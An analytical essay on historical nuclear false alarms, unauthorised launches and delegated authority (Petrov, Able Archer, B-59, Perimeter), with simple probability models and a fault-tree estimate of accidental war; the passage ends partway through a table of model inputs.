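Petrov made the right call under great pressure, but it probably wasn't the only thing preventing a nuclear war. The popular story that he prevented one leaves out the warning-system headquarters and the General Staff, which both stood between him and the Soviet leader. Chatham House writes that the alarm could very easily have led to nuclear retaliation, but also that the Soviet posture was probably launch under attack, not launch on warning. Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, went further in an interview for Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With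 Russia* (2020), saying that the standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory. If so, a wrong report from Petrov would probably have caused at most a preliminary command, which prepares the system to carry out a later launch order.

### VRYAN and Able Archer

Soviet leaders also had software for judging how dangerous the political situation was. The KGB's VRYAN program, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack", dates from 1979, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*, citing a 1990 study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, reports that it used more than 40,000 weighted pieces of data. An excerpt of the study released by the National Archives says the program was meant to measure the balance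 of power and warn when Soviet strength had declined so far that a pre-emptive attack might be justified.

In a related intelligence effort, Operation RYaN, agents looked for signs that the West was preparing a first strike. Chatham House says their reports were often inflated and inaccurate, and created demand for more.

This kind of collection can inflate a score, as a simplified example shows. Suppose agents watch 100 independent indicators, such as lights on late in a defence ministry, and each looks unusual 10% of the time in peace and 30% of the time before an attack. In an ordinary week, about ten look unusual and 90 look normal. Together, these readings should reduce the odds of an attack by a factor of more than 100,000. If agents report only the ten unusual ones and the program ignores the rest, it instead raises the odds by a factor of about 59,000, even though every report is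 accurate and its arithmetic is correct for the reports it receives. VRYAN may not have worked this way, but any scoring system has the same weakness if people send it mainly the evidence they were told to find.

In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in moving from conventional to nuclear war. That year's exercise had several new features for Soviet agents to report. The National Security Archive lists a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers, which was part of a larger exercise that included Able Archer, a move to an alternate war headquarters, and new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. On 8 or 9 November, Soviet intelligence told its stations in Western Europe that NATO forces had gone on high alert. According to Chatham House, the Soviet Union moved nuclear missiles to their launch sites and raised the readiness of air units in Eastern Europe.

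The exercise finished on 11 November without any evidence having cleared the alarm, and the United States hadn't responded to the Soviet alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, had noticed unusual Soviet activity but advised against raising American readiness. The US warning system hadn't reported the activity. Perroots later wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised if he had known the full extent of the activity. The warning system's failure to detect it may therefore have helped to keep the peace.

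Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. The National Security Archive (2014) acknowledged that some people doubted there had been a genuine war scare. After winning the release of the advisory board's report, the National Security Archive (2015) concluded that the scare was real. The National Security Archive (2018) later added that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch, only of a greater risk of war through miscalculation. This more modest claim seems right, because the evidence for a military alert is fairly good but Soviet leaders' memoirs hardly mention Able Archer.

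### January 1995: the Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators at Olenegorsk thought it looked like a Trident missile from an American submarine. Even a single missile was worrying, because Russian officers feared that an attack might begin with one high-altitude nuclear explosion to blind their radars.

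The operators cleared the alarm by following the rocket's path, which led towards Spitsbergen, away from Russia. According to most accounts, this took minutes, though one Russian newspaper reported that the whole episode lasted about half an hour. Norway had sent Russia a letter in December giving the launch site and a range of dates, but the letter apparently never reached the radar crews.

President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. A former CIA official later called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Podvig told Russia Matters that the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin and that the briefcase scene may well have been staged a day later. He rated the danger at about 3 out of 10. People in Moscow had reasons to exaggerate, since the war in Chechnya had damaged Russia's military reputation and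 the services that ran the warning system were trying to avoid a takeover by the missile forces. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote, however, that the system activated the briefcase automatically, but that the alert reportedly never reached the launch crews. In either version, nobody seems to have come close to ordering a launch.

### January 2018: Hawaii

On the morning of 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a false alert to the whole state, warning of an incoming ballistic missile and stating "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". According to the Federal Communications Commission's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, the agency took 13 minutes to announce on social media that the alert was false and 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system.

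The alert began with an unannounced drill during a shift change. ABC7 reported that the supervisor played a recording that contained both "exercise, exercise, exercise" and "this is not a drill". The officer who sent the alert said he had thought the threat was real. Next TV's *FCC* reported that investigators were at first unsure whether to believe him, but their final report accepted his account. The agency didn't require a second officer to confirm an alert, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*, and it had no plan for withdrawing one.

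A state agency sent this alarm to the public, outside the chain that warns the president. It is relevant to nuclear war only indirectly, in that another government might see a population taking shelter during a crisis and wonder what its leaders were planning.

### Would a classifier have known better?

Suppose that each warning centre had used a present-day machine learning classifier to decide whether its sensor data showed an attack.

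| Alarm | What cleared it | Would the classifier have had this information? |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Satellites and radars showed no attack | Yes, if it took data directly from the sensors |
| June 1980 | The same, and the command posts' numbers conflicted | Sensor data yes; the other posts' screens only with a special link |
| September 1983 | Five missiles seemed too few, no radar confirmed them, and Petrov distrusted the system | The number and radar data yes; Petrov's experience no |
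| Able Archer | Nothing; the exercise ended | No |
| 1995 | The rocket's path led away from Russia | Yes, but not the Norwegian letter |
| 2018 | Staff realised that it was a drill | No, though it would have had no missile to report |

The classifier's position in the system matters as much as its accuracy. In 1979, a classifier reading raw sensor data would have found no attack, while one reading NORAD's processed display would probably have reported an attack with high confidence, because the simulation was designed to look like one. In June 1980, the fault occurred after the analysis was finished, so even a perfect classifier's report of "no attack" from NORAD would have been changed to 2,020 missiles before it reached Strategic Air Command.

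Better classification would have helped more with two lesser alarms, because each involved a real object that better software might have identified. According to *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), a West Coast radar reported "with high confidence" on 3 October 1979 that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. The radar had detected an old rocket body close to falling out of orbit. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles in training, and the predicted path of one looked unusual. Each event led to a threat assessment conference.

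Petrov's rule that a real attack would be large would be easy to program. A system using it would have correctly rejected the 1983 and 1995 alarms but accepted the false one in 1979, when the screens showed a large attack. It would also dismiss the single blinding explosion that Russian officers feared. Chatham House similarly argues that programmers could include factors such as the number of missiles but couldn't anticipate every situation.

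A current system would probably recognise the reflections that caused the 1983 false alarm, because engineers have since collected years of data on such effects. In 1983 the satellites were new, and there were few examples to learn from. The Soviet computer already tried to distinguish real launches from harmless light, but it gave the false alarm its highest confidence rating.

### What near misses prove

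After the 1979 alarm, Brown told Carter that the system corrects its errors before they spread dangerously. Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly" in June 1980, because people had caught the computer's mistake. This is the high-reliability view, which holds that organisations can run dangerous technology safely if they have overlapping safeguards, train their staff well and learn from errors. On this view, each false alarm that officers catch is evidence that the safeguards work.

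The political scientist Scott Sagan interprets the same events using normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed from industrial disasters. The theory concerns systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault spreads before anyone can stop it. It holds that such systems will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful their operators are, and that extra safeguards can create new ways to fail.

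The false alarms of June 1980 fit the first half of this theory very well. A message used to test the lines carried the false warning of an attack, the search for the fault caused another alert, and a conference called to end the alarm led to an aircraft taking off. But the coupling was looser than the theory requires. Officers had time to telephone each other and compare screens, and no bomber took off.

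Sagan answers that the timing was lucky. The National Security Archive summarises his argument as saying that officials might have done something more dangerous if an alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. An alarm could plausibly have coincided with missile tests, since the Soviet training launches of March 1980 came less than three months before the chip failed. In a crisis, NORAD's formula would already have counted the intelligence as a sign of attack.

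The absence of a nuclear war can't settle this dispute, for the same reason that it couldn't refute the brinkmanship models. Suppose a serious alarm has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a nuclear war on the high-reliability view and a 1 in 20 chance on Sagan's. The chance of five alarms passing without a war is then 99.95% on the first view and 77% on the second. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should now be about 56% confident in the first. It would take about sixty alarms without a war to make the odds 20 to 1 in its favour. Even the small shift to 56% may be too large, because if a nuclear war would have ended research on nuclear history, anyone able to study the record would find no such war in it, whichever view was right.

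The details of each alarm are more informative than its outcome. In both 1979 and 1980, an important safeguard was that sensor data reached the command posts by a route the fault didn't affect. Neither alarm shows how officers would have handled a fault that corrupted both routes, which would have been much harder. It also matters whether the repairs worked. Brown called the 1979 alarm reassuring, but after June 1980 he wrote that the new incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system". According to testimony summarised in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, false events still hadn't stopped several years later.

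The surviving records may understate or overstate the danger. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false data from its own computers, and the public did not learn of the alarm of 28 May 1980 until 2012. Brown advised Carter to be "brutally honest internally" while fixing the system with as little publicity as possible, so dangerous errors may be missing from the public record. But a government can also gain from making an alarm sound worse than it was, as with Yeltsin's briefcase. Soviet records are particularly thin, and Petrov's alarm remained secret until the 1990s. Most well-documented alarms are American, probably more because American archives are open than because American computers were worse.

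## Weapon accidents, unauthorised acts and delegated authority

A nuclear weapon can explode, or a missile can take off, even when no sensor has reported an attack. Few of these events would amount to a nuclear war on their own. The larger danger is that a government mistakes one for an attack or feels it has to respond.

### Weapon accidents

On the night of 23 January 1961, a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Each bomb could have exploded with the force of nearly 4 million tons of TNT. Both were set to "safe", but the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014) explains that the crash set off mechanical steps that a person normally has to start.

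One bomb landed intact. Arms Control Wonk (2013) reports that Parker Jones of Sandia National Laboratories, which works on the safety of American warheads, noted that three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed and only a low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. On the other bomb, searchers found the switch set to "arm". According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the impact had probably turned it, but the break-up of the aircraft had also damaged the contacts, so the switch didn't work.

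At Goldsboro, the break-up of a single aircraft defeated three of a bomb's four safety devices at once. Multiplying the devices' individual failure rates therefore badly understates the risk that all four will fail. If each failed in one crash in 100, multiplication would give a combined failure rate of one crash in 100 million, which is correct only if the failures are independent.

In September 1980, an airman servicing a Titan II missile at Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket down the silo, where it punctured a fuel tank. Hours later the missile exploded, killing one man and throwing its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but the warhead didn't detonate.

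Neither accident could have launched a weapon at another country. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) includes both in a dataset of 60 historical incidents, but it counts an accidental or unauthorised detonation as nuclear war only if it leads one state to attack another. That could happen if leaders mistook an accident for the start of an attack.

Scott Sagan gives the example of a B-52 that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968. The bomber was there to watch the missile-warning radar, so that commanders could tell a broken communications link from an attack. If one of its bombs had exploded near the base, the United States could have lost the radar and the aircraft together, which was how a Soviet attack was expected to begin. After the crash, the Pentagon stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock.

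### India's missile in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no nuclear warhead, landed about 124 kilometres inside the country and killed nobody. Two days later, India's defence ministry blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. The air force later dismissed three officers for departing from procedure.

Bloomberg reported that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because something about the launch seemed wrong. Relations were fairly calm at the time. In May 2025, the two countries were fighting and India deliberately fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases, so a stray missile that week would have been very hard to recognise as a mistake. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one of the BrahMos missiles carried a nuclear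 warhead.

### Three incidents on one day in 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the best-documented case of leaders losing some control of their forces while trying hard to keep it. Three of its most dangerous incidents happened on 27 October 1962.

Captain Charles Maultsby took off from Alaska in a U-2 spy plane to collect air samples near the North Pole for a programme monitoring Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights made it hard to navigate by the stars, and he strayed into Soviet airspace. The National Security Archive (2008) recounts that Soviet fighters tried to intercept him and that Alaska's air defence command sent up two F-102 fighters armed with nuclear missiles to bring him home. The F-102s carried these weapons because of standard alert procedures, as Pauly and McDermott point out, and no leader had chosen to send nuclear weapons towards the Soviet border that day.

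The Air Force could follow Maultsby's route by listening to Soviet air defence communications, but Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara did not learn of the flight until 101 minutes after the plane crossed the border. According to HistoryNet, Kennedy said, "There's always some sonofabitch who doesn't get the word." Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

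Meanwhile, Major Rudolf Anderson was flying another U-2 over Cuba. Soviet generals there feared he had photographed nuclear cruise missiles 15 miles from the American base at Guantánamo. In a second account, General Leonid Garbuz recalled that he and General Stepan Grechko tried several times to reach their commander, Issa Pliyev, and had no time to contact Moscow (National Security Archive, 2008). Pliyev had asked Moscow more than once for permission to shoot down spy planes and had received no answer. Grechko decided they should take responsibility themselves, and a missile crew shot the plane down, killing Anderson.

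The shooting down of Anderson's U-2 was an unauthorised act with a conventional weapon, but in Washington it looked like a decision by Khrushchev. Pauly and McDermott cite the political scientist Robert Jervis's finding that leaders overestimate how unified their opponents are, while remaining well aware of the divisions on their own side. That would explain how Washington saw the attack. Kennedy chose not to retaliate. Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers*, uses the term "accidental escalation" for cases in which leaders know the other side's limits but part of their forces crosses one by mistake. Maultsby's flight fits that description well, but Anderson's death fits it less well because Garbuz and Grechko acted deliberately.

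### What happened on B-59

The third incident took place in the Atlantic, where American destroyers were dropping practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine, B-59, surface. The American crews didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The United States had sent Moscow a description of its signals for ordering submarines to surface, but according to the National Security Archive, the submarine captains say they never received it. The temperature on B-59 had passed 45°C, and men were fainting from the heat and bad air.

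The evidence is much messier than the popular version, in which the captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire the torpedo, the three senior officers voted, and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saved the world by voting no. It comes mainly from the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*; a 2012 interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines; and Arkhipov's 1997 talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. The historian Serhii Plokhy has since combined these and other sources.

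| Account | Where the submarine was | What Savitsky did |
|---|---|---|
| Orlov | Submerged, under depth charges | Ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo, then calmed down, consulted two officers and surfaced |
| Ketov | On the surface, with aircraft overhead | Ordered a dive and called for the torpedo, but a signalman was blocking the ladder and Arkhipov called him back |
| Plokhy | Both | Had the torpedo readied before surfacing, then tried to dive and fire after aircraft dropped flares |
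| Arkhipov | On the surface | Gave no order, because searchlights had blinded him and he couldn't tell what was happening |

Orlov led the radio-intercept team and didn't see the exchange on the conning tower, and Ketov wasn't on board. Arkhipov was there, but he never mentioned the nuclear torpedo except when referring to a newspaper headline, and he considered the story part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces. Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, reported that the other submarine commanders didn't believe Savitsky would have given such an order. Ten years later, Ketov said that Savitsky had given it.

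The accounts also conflict on how far the order got. The National Security Archive (2022) says it never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. But Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of Plokhy's book, quotes that officer passing on an order to prepare to fire. The review also says Plokhy doesn't confirm the famous vote.

Savitsky probably called for the torpedo, since several men who served on the submarine say he did. The claim that Arkhipov was the only safeguard against a launch is much less certain. Svetlana Savranskaya, who has interviewed many of the submariners, said that two other officers would have had to confirm any order to fire.

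It isn't clear whether firing B-59's nuclear torpedo would have been unauthorised. The National Security Archive says the captains had spoken instructions to use the nuclear torpedoes if the Americans attacked and holed their submarines. On another submarine, B-130, the officer guarding the torpedo said that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. If he was right, a launch from B-59 would have been unauthorised. If the spoken instructions applied and Savitsky wrongly believed his submarine had been hit, he would have been using authority he had, but by mistake. That would have been close to an inadvertent launch, except that a captain rather than a president would have made the decision.

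B-130's captain, Nikolai Shumkov, had ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo tubes, including the nuclear one, to impress the Communist Party's political officer. He then told his men that he did not intend to fire the nuclear torpedo, because they "would go up with it". Orlov thought an accident caused by exhausted men and failing machinery was more likely than a deliberate launch.

### Always and never

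Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, describes the problem behind all these cases. A nuclear state wants a weapon that always goes off when its leaders order it to and never otherwise, but these two aims can conflict. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. Most ways of controlling nuclear weapons help with one aim but make the other somewhat harder to achieve.

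| Measure | Effect on "never" | Effect on "always" |
|---|---|---|
| Coded locks | A thief or a disobedient crew can't arm the weapon | An attack may destroy the people or links that would send the code |
| Two-person rule | One person can't launch alone | Either person can block a valid order by refusing, or by being dead |
| Predelegation | More people can start a nuclear war | Killing the leaders doesn't prevent retaliation |

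In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American weapons stationed in Europe, partly because allied troops had physical control of some of them. Military commanders worried more that weapons might not work when ordered. Bruce Blair claimed that Strategic Air Command set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, so that a missing code couldn't delay a launch. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code. American missile submarines could launch without a code from outside until the late 1990s, and British ones still can, so that they can retaliate even if they lose contact with command.

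With enough people, a voting rule can reduce both the risk of an unauthorised launch and the risk that a valid order isn't carried out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each officer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to launch without authority and a 1 in 100 chance of failing to carry out a valid order. Requiring two officers to act together reduces the chance of an unauthorised launch to 1 in a million, but raises the chance of failing to carry out a valid order to about 2%. With five such crews, any two of which can fire, as in an American missile squadron, the chance of an unauthorised launch falls to about 1 in 100 billion and the chance of failing to launch on a valid order falls to less than 1 in a million.

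As with the sensors, requiring several officers to agree works only if their errors are independent. The men on B-59 shared the same heat, the same explosions and the same lack of news. Suppose that in one crisis in 10,000 a whole crew comes to believe that war has started, and each officer then has an even chance of agreeing to fire. Three officers would all agree in about one crisis in 80,000, compared with one in a billion if their errors were independent. A third officer on board helps, but a working radio link to Moscow would probably have helped more.

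### Who has delegated authority

Predelegation answers the fear that an enemy could escape retaliation by killing a few leaders. The evidence about who has used it is uneven.

For much of the Cold War, the United States delegated authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower authorised senior commanders to use them if an attack was under way and they couldn't reach the president in time. Kennedy and Johnson kept versions of this arrangement.

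The Soviet Union came close to predelegation in Cuba. Before the crisis, Pliyev seems to have had spoken permission to use short-range nuclear weapons against an American invasion if he lost contact with Moscow. The defence ministry drafted a written version, but the minister never signed it. Once the crisis began, Moscow told Pliyev not to use nuclear weapons without its approval. The captains' spoken instructions, if accounts of them are right, were another form of predelegation.

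British prime ministers write a letter to each missile submarine commander, to be opened if an attack has destroyed the government. The letter may tell the commander to retaliate, tell them not to, or leave the decision to them. In 2022, North Korea adopted a law providing for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers its command system, though nobody outside the country knows how it would carry this out. Pauly and McDermott note that analysts still debate how far Pakistan's leadership would loosen its control over short-range weapons in a crisis. There is little public evidence either way about China, India, France and Israel.

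### Perimeter

The Soviet Union's other answer to the same fear was Perimeter, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand". It went into service in 1985. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who worked on it, above all the retired colonel Valery Yarynich, and from *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history by the journalist David Hoffman. They describe a sequence like this:

1. In a crisis, the leadership or the General Staff switches the system on. In normal times it can't start a launch.
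2. Sensors look for light, radiation, ground shocks and pressure waves from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect explosions, the system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If they do, it waits, because somebody with authority is presumably alive.
4. If the links are dead, the authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If the officers decide to go ahead, they launch command rockets, which fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

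The human part of this system is the small crew in the bunker. According to Hoffman, the Soviet leadership considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. It is hard to know how much protection the officers add. They would be junior, cut off and surrounded by signs that their country had been destroyed. They would have been trained to proceed, but Yarynich thought they might refuse.

Requiring both explosions and silence makes sense because silence alone is weak evidence of an attack. Suppose that the chance of an attack in a crisis is 1 in 1,000, that an attack always cuts the communication links, and that the links also fail by themselves 1% of the time. An officer who hears nothing from Moscow should then put the probability of an attack at only about 9%. If the sensors also report explosions, which they do falsely in only 1 in 10,000 crises, the probability rises to about 99.9%.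 But one event could cause both signs, such as a weapon accident near a command centre. If such an event had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the probability of an attack would be only about 91%.

Barrett counts Perimeter falsely indicating an attack as one of three main routes to an inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, along with early-warning errors and the escalation of a conventional war. Yarynich saw Perimeter as a safety measure, because a Soviet leader facing a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack proved real. Both views can be right, since Perimeter adds one way for a war to start by mistake but makes it less tempting to launch on warning, which was probably the greater danger. It could reduce that temptation even if the Americans didn't know about it, which may be why the Soviet government kept it secret.

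Perimeter apparently still exists. The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in 2011 that it was on duty, and a former chief of staff of those forces, Viktor Yesin, said in 2018 that Russia had improved it. In July 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the "Dead Hand" in an online argument with Donald Trump, who responded by announcing he was moving two submarines. These statements don't show whether officers still make the final decision, which is important for proposals to let AI run such a system.

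### Unauthorised launches in the models

Most models of nuclear crises leave out disobedient officers or, like Schram's and Powell's, include them only as part of a general risk of accident. Barrett's diagrams separate escalation that leaders misjudge from escalation that subordinates cause by mistake, but they still treat each as an event with a probability rather than as somebody's choice.

Other theorists argue that leaders can choose loose control to make a threat credible. Pauly and McDermott argue that a leader can raise the risk by delegating authority, doing without coded locks, or letting pilots fly dangerously close to the other side. They think this suits a state that threatens early nuclear use against a stronger conventional army, as Pakistan does, better than one that promises to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation. They also cite research by Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser,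 who think stationing weapons on an ally's territory is partly a way to create a risk of accidental or unauthorised use.

Deliberately creating risk doesn't guarantee bargaining power. In October 1969, Richard Nixon sent eighteen nuclear-armed B-52s towards Soviet airspace to suggest that he might do anything to end the Vietnam War. One base used untrained crews to load the bombers, and two bombers flew so close together that Strategic Air Command later called the operation unsafe. But the North Vietnamese thought Nixon was calculating and only pretending to be reckless, and they made no concessions.

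There seems to be no formal model of a nuclear crisis in which leaders and the officers who hold the weapons are separate players. Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) has the right structure, in which civilians decide how closely to monitor the armed forces, and officers decide whether to do what the civilians want, knowing they may be caught and punished if they don't. But it is a general theory of civil-military relations, and punishment is a weak deterrent for an officer who thinks a nuclear war has already begun. Pauly and McDermott mention the same principal-agent problem, in which a leader can't fully control someone acting on their behalf, but they analyse one decision-maker at a time.

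A simple example shows what such a model could add. The challenger in the deterrence example holds back if it sees more than about a 9% chance of a fight. It knows that the defending leader would never use nuclear weapons over a border province, but that a local commander with the authority to fire would do so 20% of the time if it attacked. Delegating authority therefore deters the attack. But if the commander also has a 0.5% chance of firing in a crisis without an attack, delegation carries a risk of its own. If the leader values losing the province as a loss of 10 and nuclear war as a loss of 1,000, the expected loss from delegation is 5 and the leader chooses it. If the chance of a mistake were 2%, the expected loss would be 20 and the leader would keep control.

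In this example, a lock that only the leader can open would remove both the danger and the deterrent, so the leader has a reason not to install one. The risk also depends on what the commander believes, which both governments can influence. The challenger could reduce the risk by keeping its aircraft away from the commander's positions, or increase it by jamming the commander's radio. A model with a single accident rate can't represent any of these choices, though they are close to the ones that Soviet captains and American destroyer crews faced in October 1962.

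## Estimates of the yearly probability of war by false alarm

Game theorists study how leaders would behave if accidents were more or less likely, but they usually leave the probability of an accident as a variable with no assigned value. A few researchers have tried to estimate it with a method from the nuclear power industry, which has had too few meltdowns to calculate their probability by counting them. An engineer divides a disaster into a chain of smaller failures, estimates how often each one happens, and multiplies the estimates. For war by false alarm, this method has produced yearly probabilities from less than 1 in 19,000 to about 1 in 50.

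### Counting alarms

Most of this work relies on one set of figures, NORAD's counts of its missile display conferences and of the more serious threat assessment conferences. Marsh (1985) published them in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School.

| Year | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|
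| 1977 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 255 | 0 |

Marsh leaves out the 1,009 to 3,815 routine display conferences that NORAD also held each year. The number of possible threats rose sixfold, but Marsh thinks this was because the sensors had become more sensitive, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the rules for calling a conference.

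Marsh rounded the rate of the six threat assessment conferences to one a year and used it to compare two postures. Under launch on warning, a single false alarm could be enough to start a war, so the expected wait for an accidental war could be as short as a year. Marsh presents this as a lower limit on the wait, since the alarm would have to last long enough to persuade a president to act on weak evidence.

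Under a launch-under-attack posture, an accidental launch requires false alarms from both satellites and radars that overlap for long enough to launch. For land-based missiles, Marsh calculated that the second alarm must come within 27 minutes of the first. If alarms arrive at random, once a year on average, the chance of this is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.00005. The expected wait is then at least 19,467 years. For submarine missiles the window is only 9 minutes, which gives 58,400 years. Marsh concluded that the United States would probably never launch by accident under this posture.

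That conclusion depends on the two alarms having separate causes. As Barrett points out, checking satellites against radars doesn't help with a fault outside both, such as the failed chip of 1980, or with an event that both register as an attack. A real missile on a harmless flight could mislead both. Marsh writes that the sensor sites had detected nothing in any of the six cases, but this can't be right for the Soviet training launches of March 1980 or for the old rocket body that a radar tracked in October 1979. If only one alarm in 1,000 had a cause that misled both types of sensor, the expected wait would fall from 19,467 years to about 950.

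Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) also used NORAD's data in *Accidental Nuclear War* but reached a much more alarming result. They estimated that if the superpowers adopted launch on warning, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. Marsh had already criticised an earlier model by Crissey and Sennott for counting every display conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and for assuming that a country would automatically retaliate if it couldn't resolve one in time. The second assumption is more doubtful, because a president can always wait.

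### Alarms that outlast the decision time

Barrett and colleagues built on this idea of a race between checking an alarm and having to act on it. They assume that operators are equally likely to resolve an alarm in any given minute, however long it has already lasted. If the mean resolution time is *y* minutes and the decision time is *w* minutes, the share of alarms still unresolved when time runs out is

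exp(–*w*/*y*)

Here is an example with illustrative inputs:

| | Decision time *w* | Mean resolution time *y* | Alarms still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 10 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 1.8% |
| Software halves the resolution time | 10 minutes | 1.25 minutes | 0.03% |
| Leaders then halve the decision time | 5 minutes | 1.25 minutes | 1.8% |

The frequency of unresolved alarms depends only on the ratio of resolution time to decision time. Halving the resolution time makes unresolved alarms about 55 times rarer, but halving the decision time as well cancels the gain. Leaders might shorten the decision time by setting an earlier deadline because answers arrive sooner, or an opponent could shorten it by moving its submarines closer.

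Small percentages matter because alarms are frequent. If a crisis lasts 30 days and each country has alarms at NORAD's 1983 rate of 255 a year, there will be about 42 alarms. If 1.8% of alarms outlast the decision time, the chance that at least one of the 42 does is about 54%, which happens to be close to Wallace and colleagues' figure. With the faster software and the full ten minutes, the chance is about 1.4%.

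The weak point is the assumption about resolution times. Barrett and colleagues say they based it mainly on mathematical reasoning and would like to check it against data. Some alarms are probably much harder to resolve than others. If 95% take an average of one minute and the other 5% take an average of 31 minutes, the overall mean is still 2.5 minutes, but 3.6% of alarms last longer than ten minutes, twice as many as the formula predicts. Software that resolved the easy alarms twice as fast would hardly change the 3.6% figure, because nearly all the alarms that last that long are hard ones.

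### Counting crises

The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman started from crises instead of alarms. In a 2008 analysis, he estimated the yearly chance of a full-scale nuclear war arising from one source, a new crisis over Cuba. Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout for Hellman's course, explains the steps:

1. Three events in 50 years could have started such a crisis, or 6% a year. They were the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba, and the American plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe.
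2. One of the three did start a crisis, which makes 2% a year.
3. The chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon is 10% to 50%.
4. Some fraction of those cases become full-scale war.

The result was 0.02% to 0.5% a year, which implies a range of 10% to 50% for the last step too. Hellman calls the yearly figure a lower bound because it leaves out every other way a war could start.

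The third step depends on whose estimate one accepts. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 at between one in three and even, while McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put them at about 1%. Hellman discounted Bundy's figure, partly because officials in Washington didn't know about the nuclear torpedoes on Soviet submarines. That is a good reason to use a figure above 1%, but it doesn't establish how far above. With Bundy's 1%, the final range would be 0.002% to 0.01% a year.

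### The fault tree

Barrett and colleagues combined the two approaches, taking alarm rates from NORAD's data and the frequency of crises from Hellman. They arranged the failures in a fault tree, a diagram with the disaster at the top and its possible causes below. The model adds the rates of causes when any one of them is enough (an "or" in the tree) and multiplies when all of them must happen (an "and").

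In calm times, three things must happen before a false alarm causes a war:

1. An alarm reaches the level of a threat assessment conference.
2. Officers promote it to a missile attack conference, which brings in the president.
3. The leader decides to launch.

The crisis branch has the same steps, but a low-level alarm can also pass the first step if operators can't resolve it within the decision time. Both branches include the chance that a terrorist's nuclear explosion looks like an attack by the other country. Across calm and crisis periods combined, terrorism produces a median of only 0.0006 top-level false alarms a year, compared with 0.01 from ordinary causes.

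The model treats alarms as a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a constant average rate. If two alarms a year reach the first step, officers promote 1% of them, and leaders launch in a third of those cases, the rate of inadvertent war is 2 × 0.01 × 1/3, or about 0.007 a year. For a rate *x*, the chance of at least one war in *t* years is 1 – exp(–*xt*). In this example, that is 0.7% in one year and 6% in ten.

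Most of the real inputs are ranges, some of them taken from Barrett and colleagues' appendix:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level alarms a year, in each country | 43 to 255 | NORAD's seven yearly counts, all equally likely |
| Threat assessment conferences a year | 0 or 2 | The same seven years |
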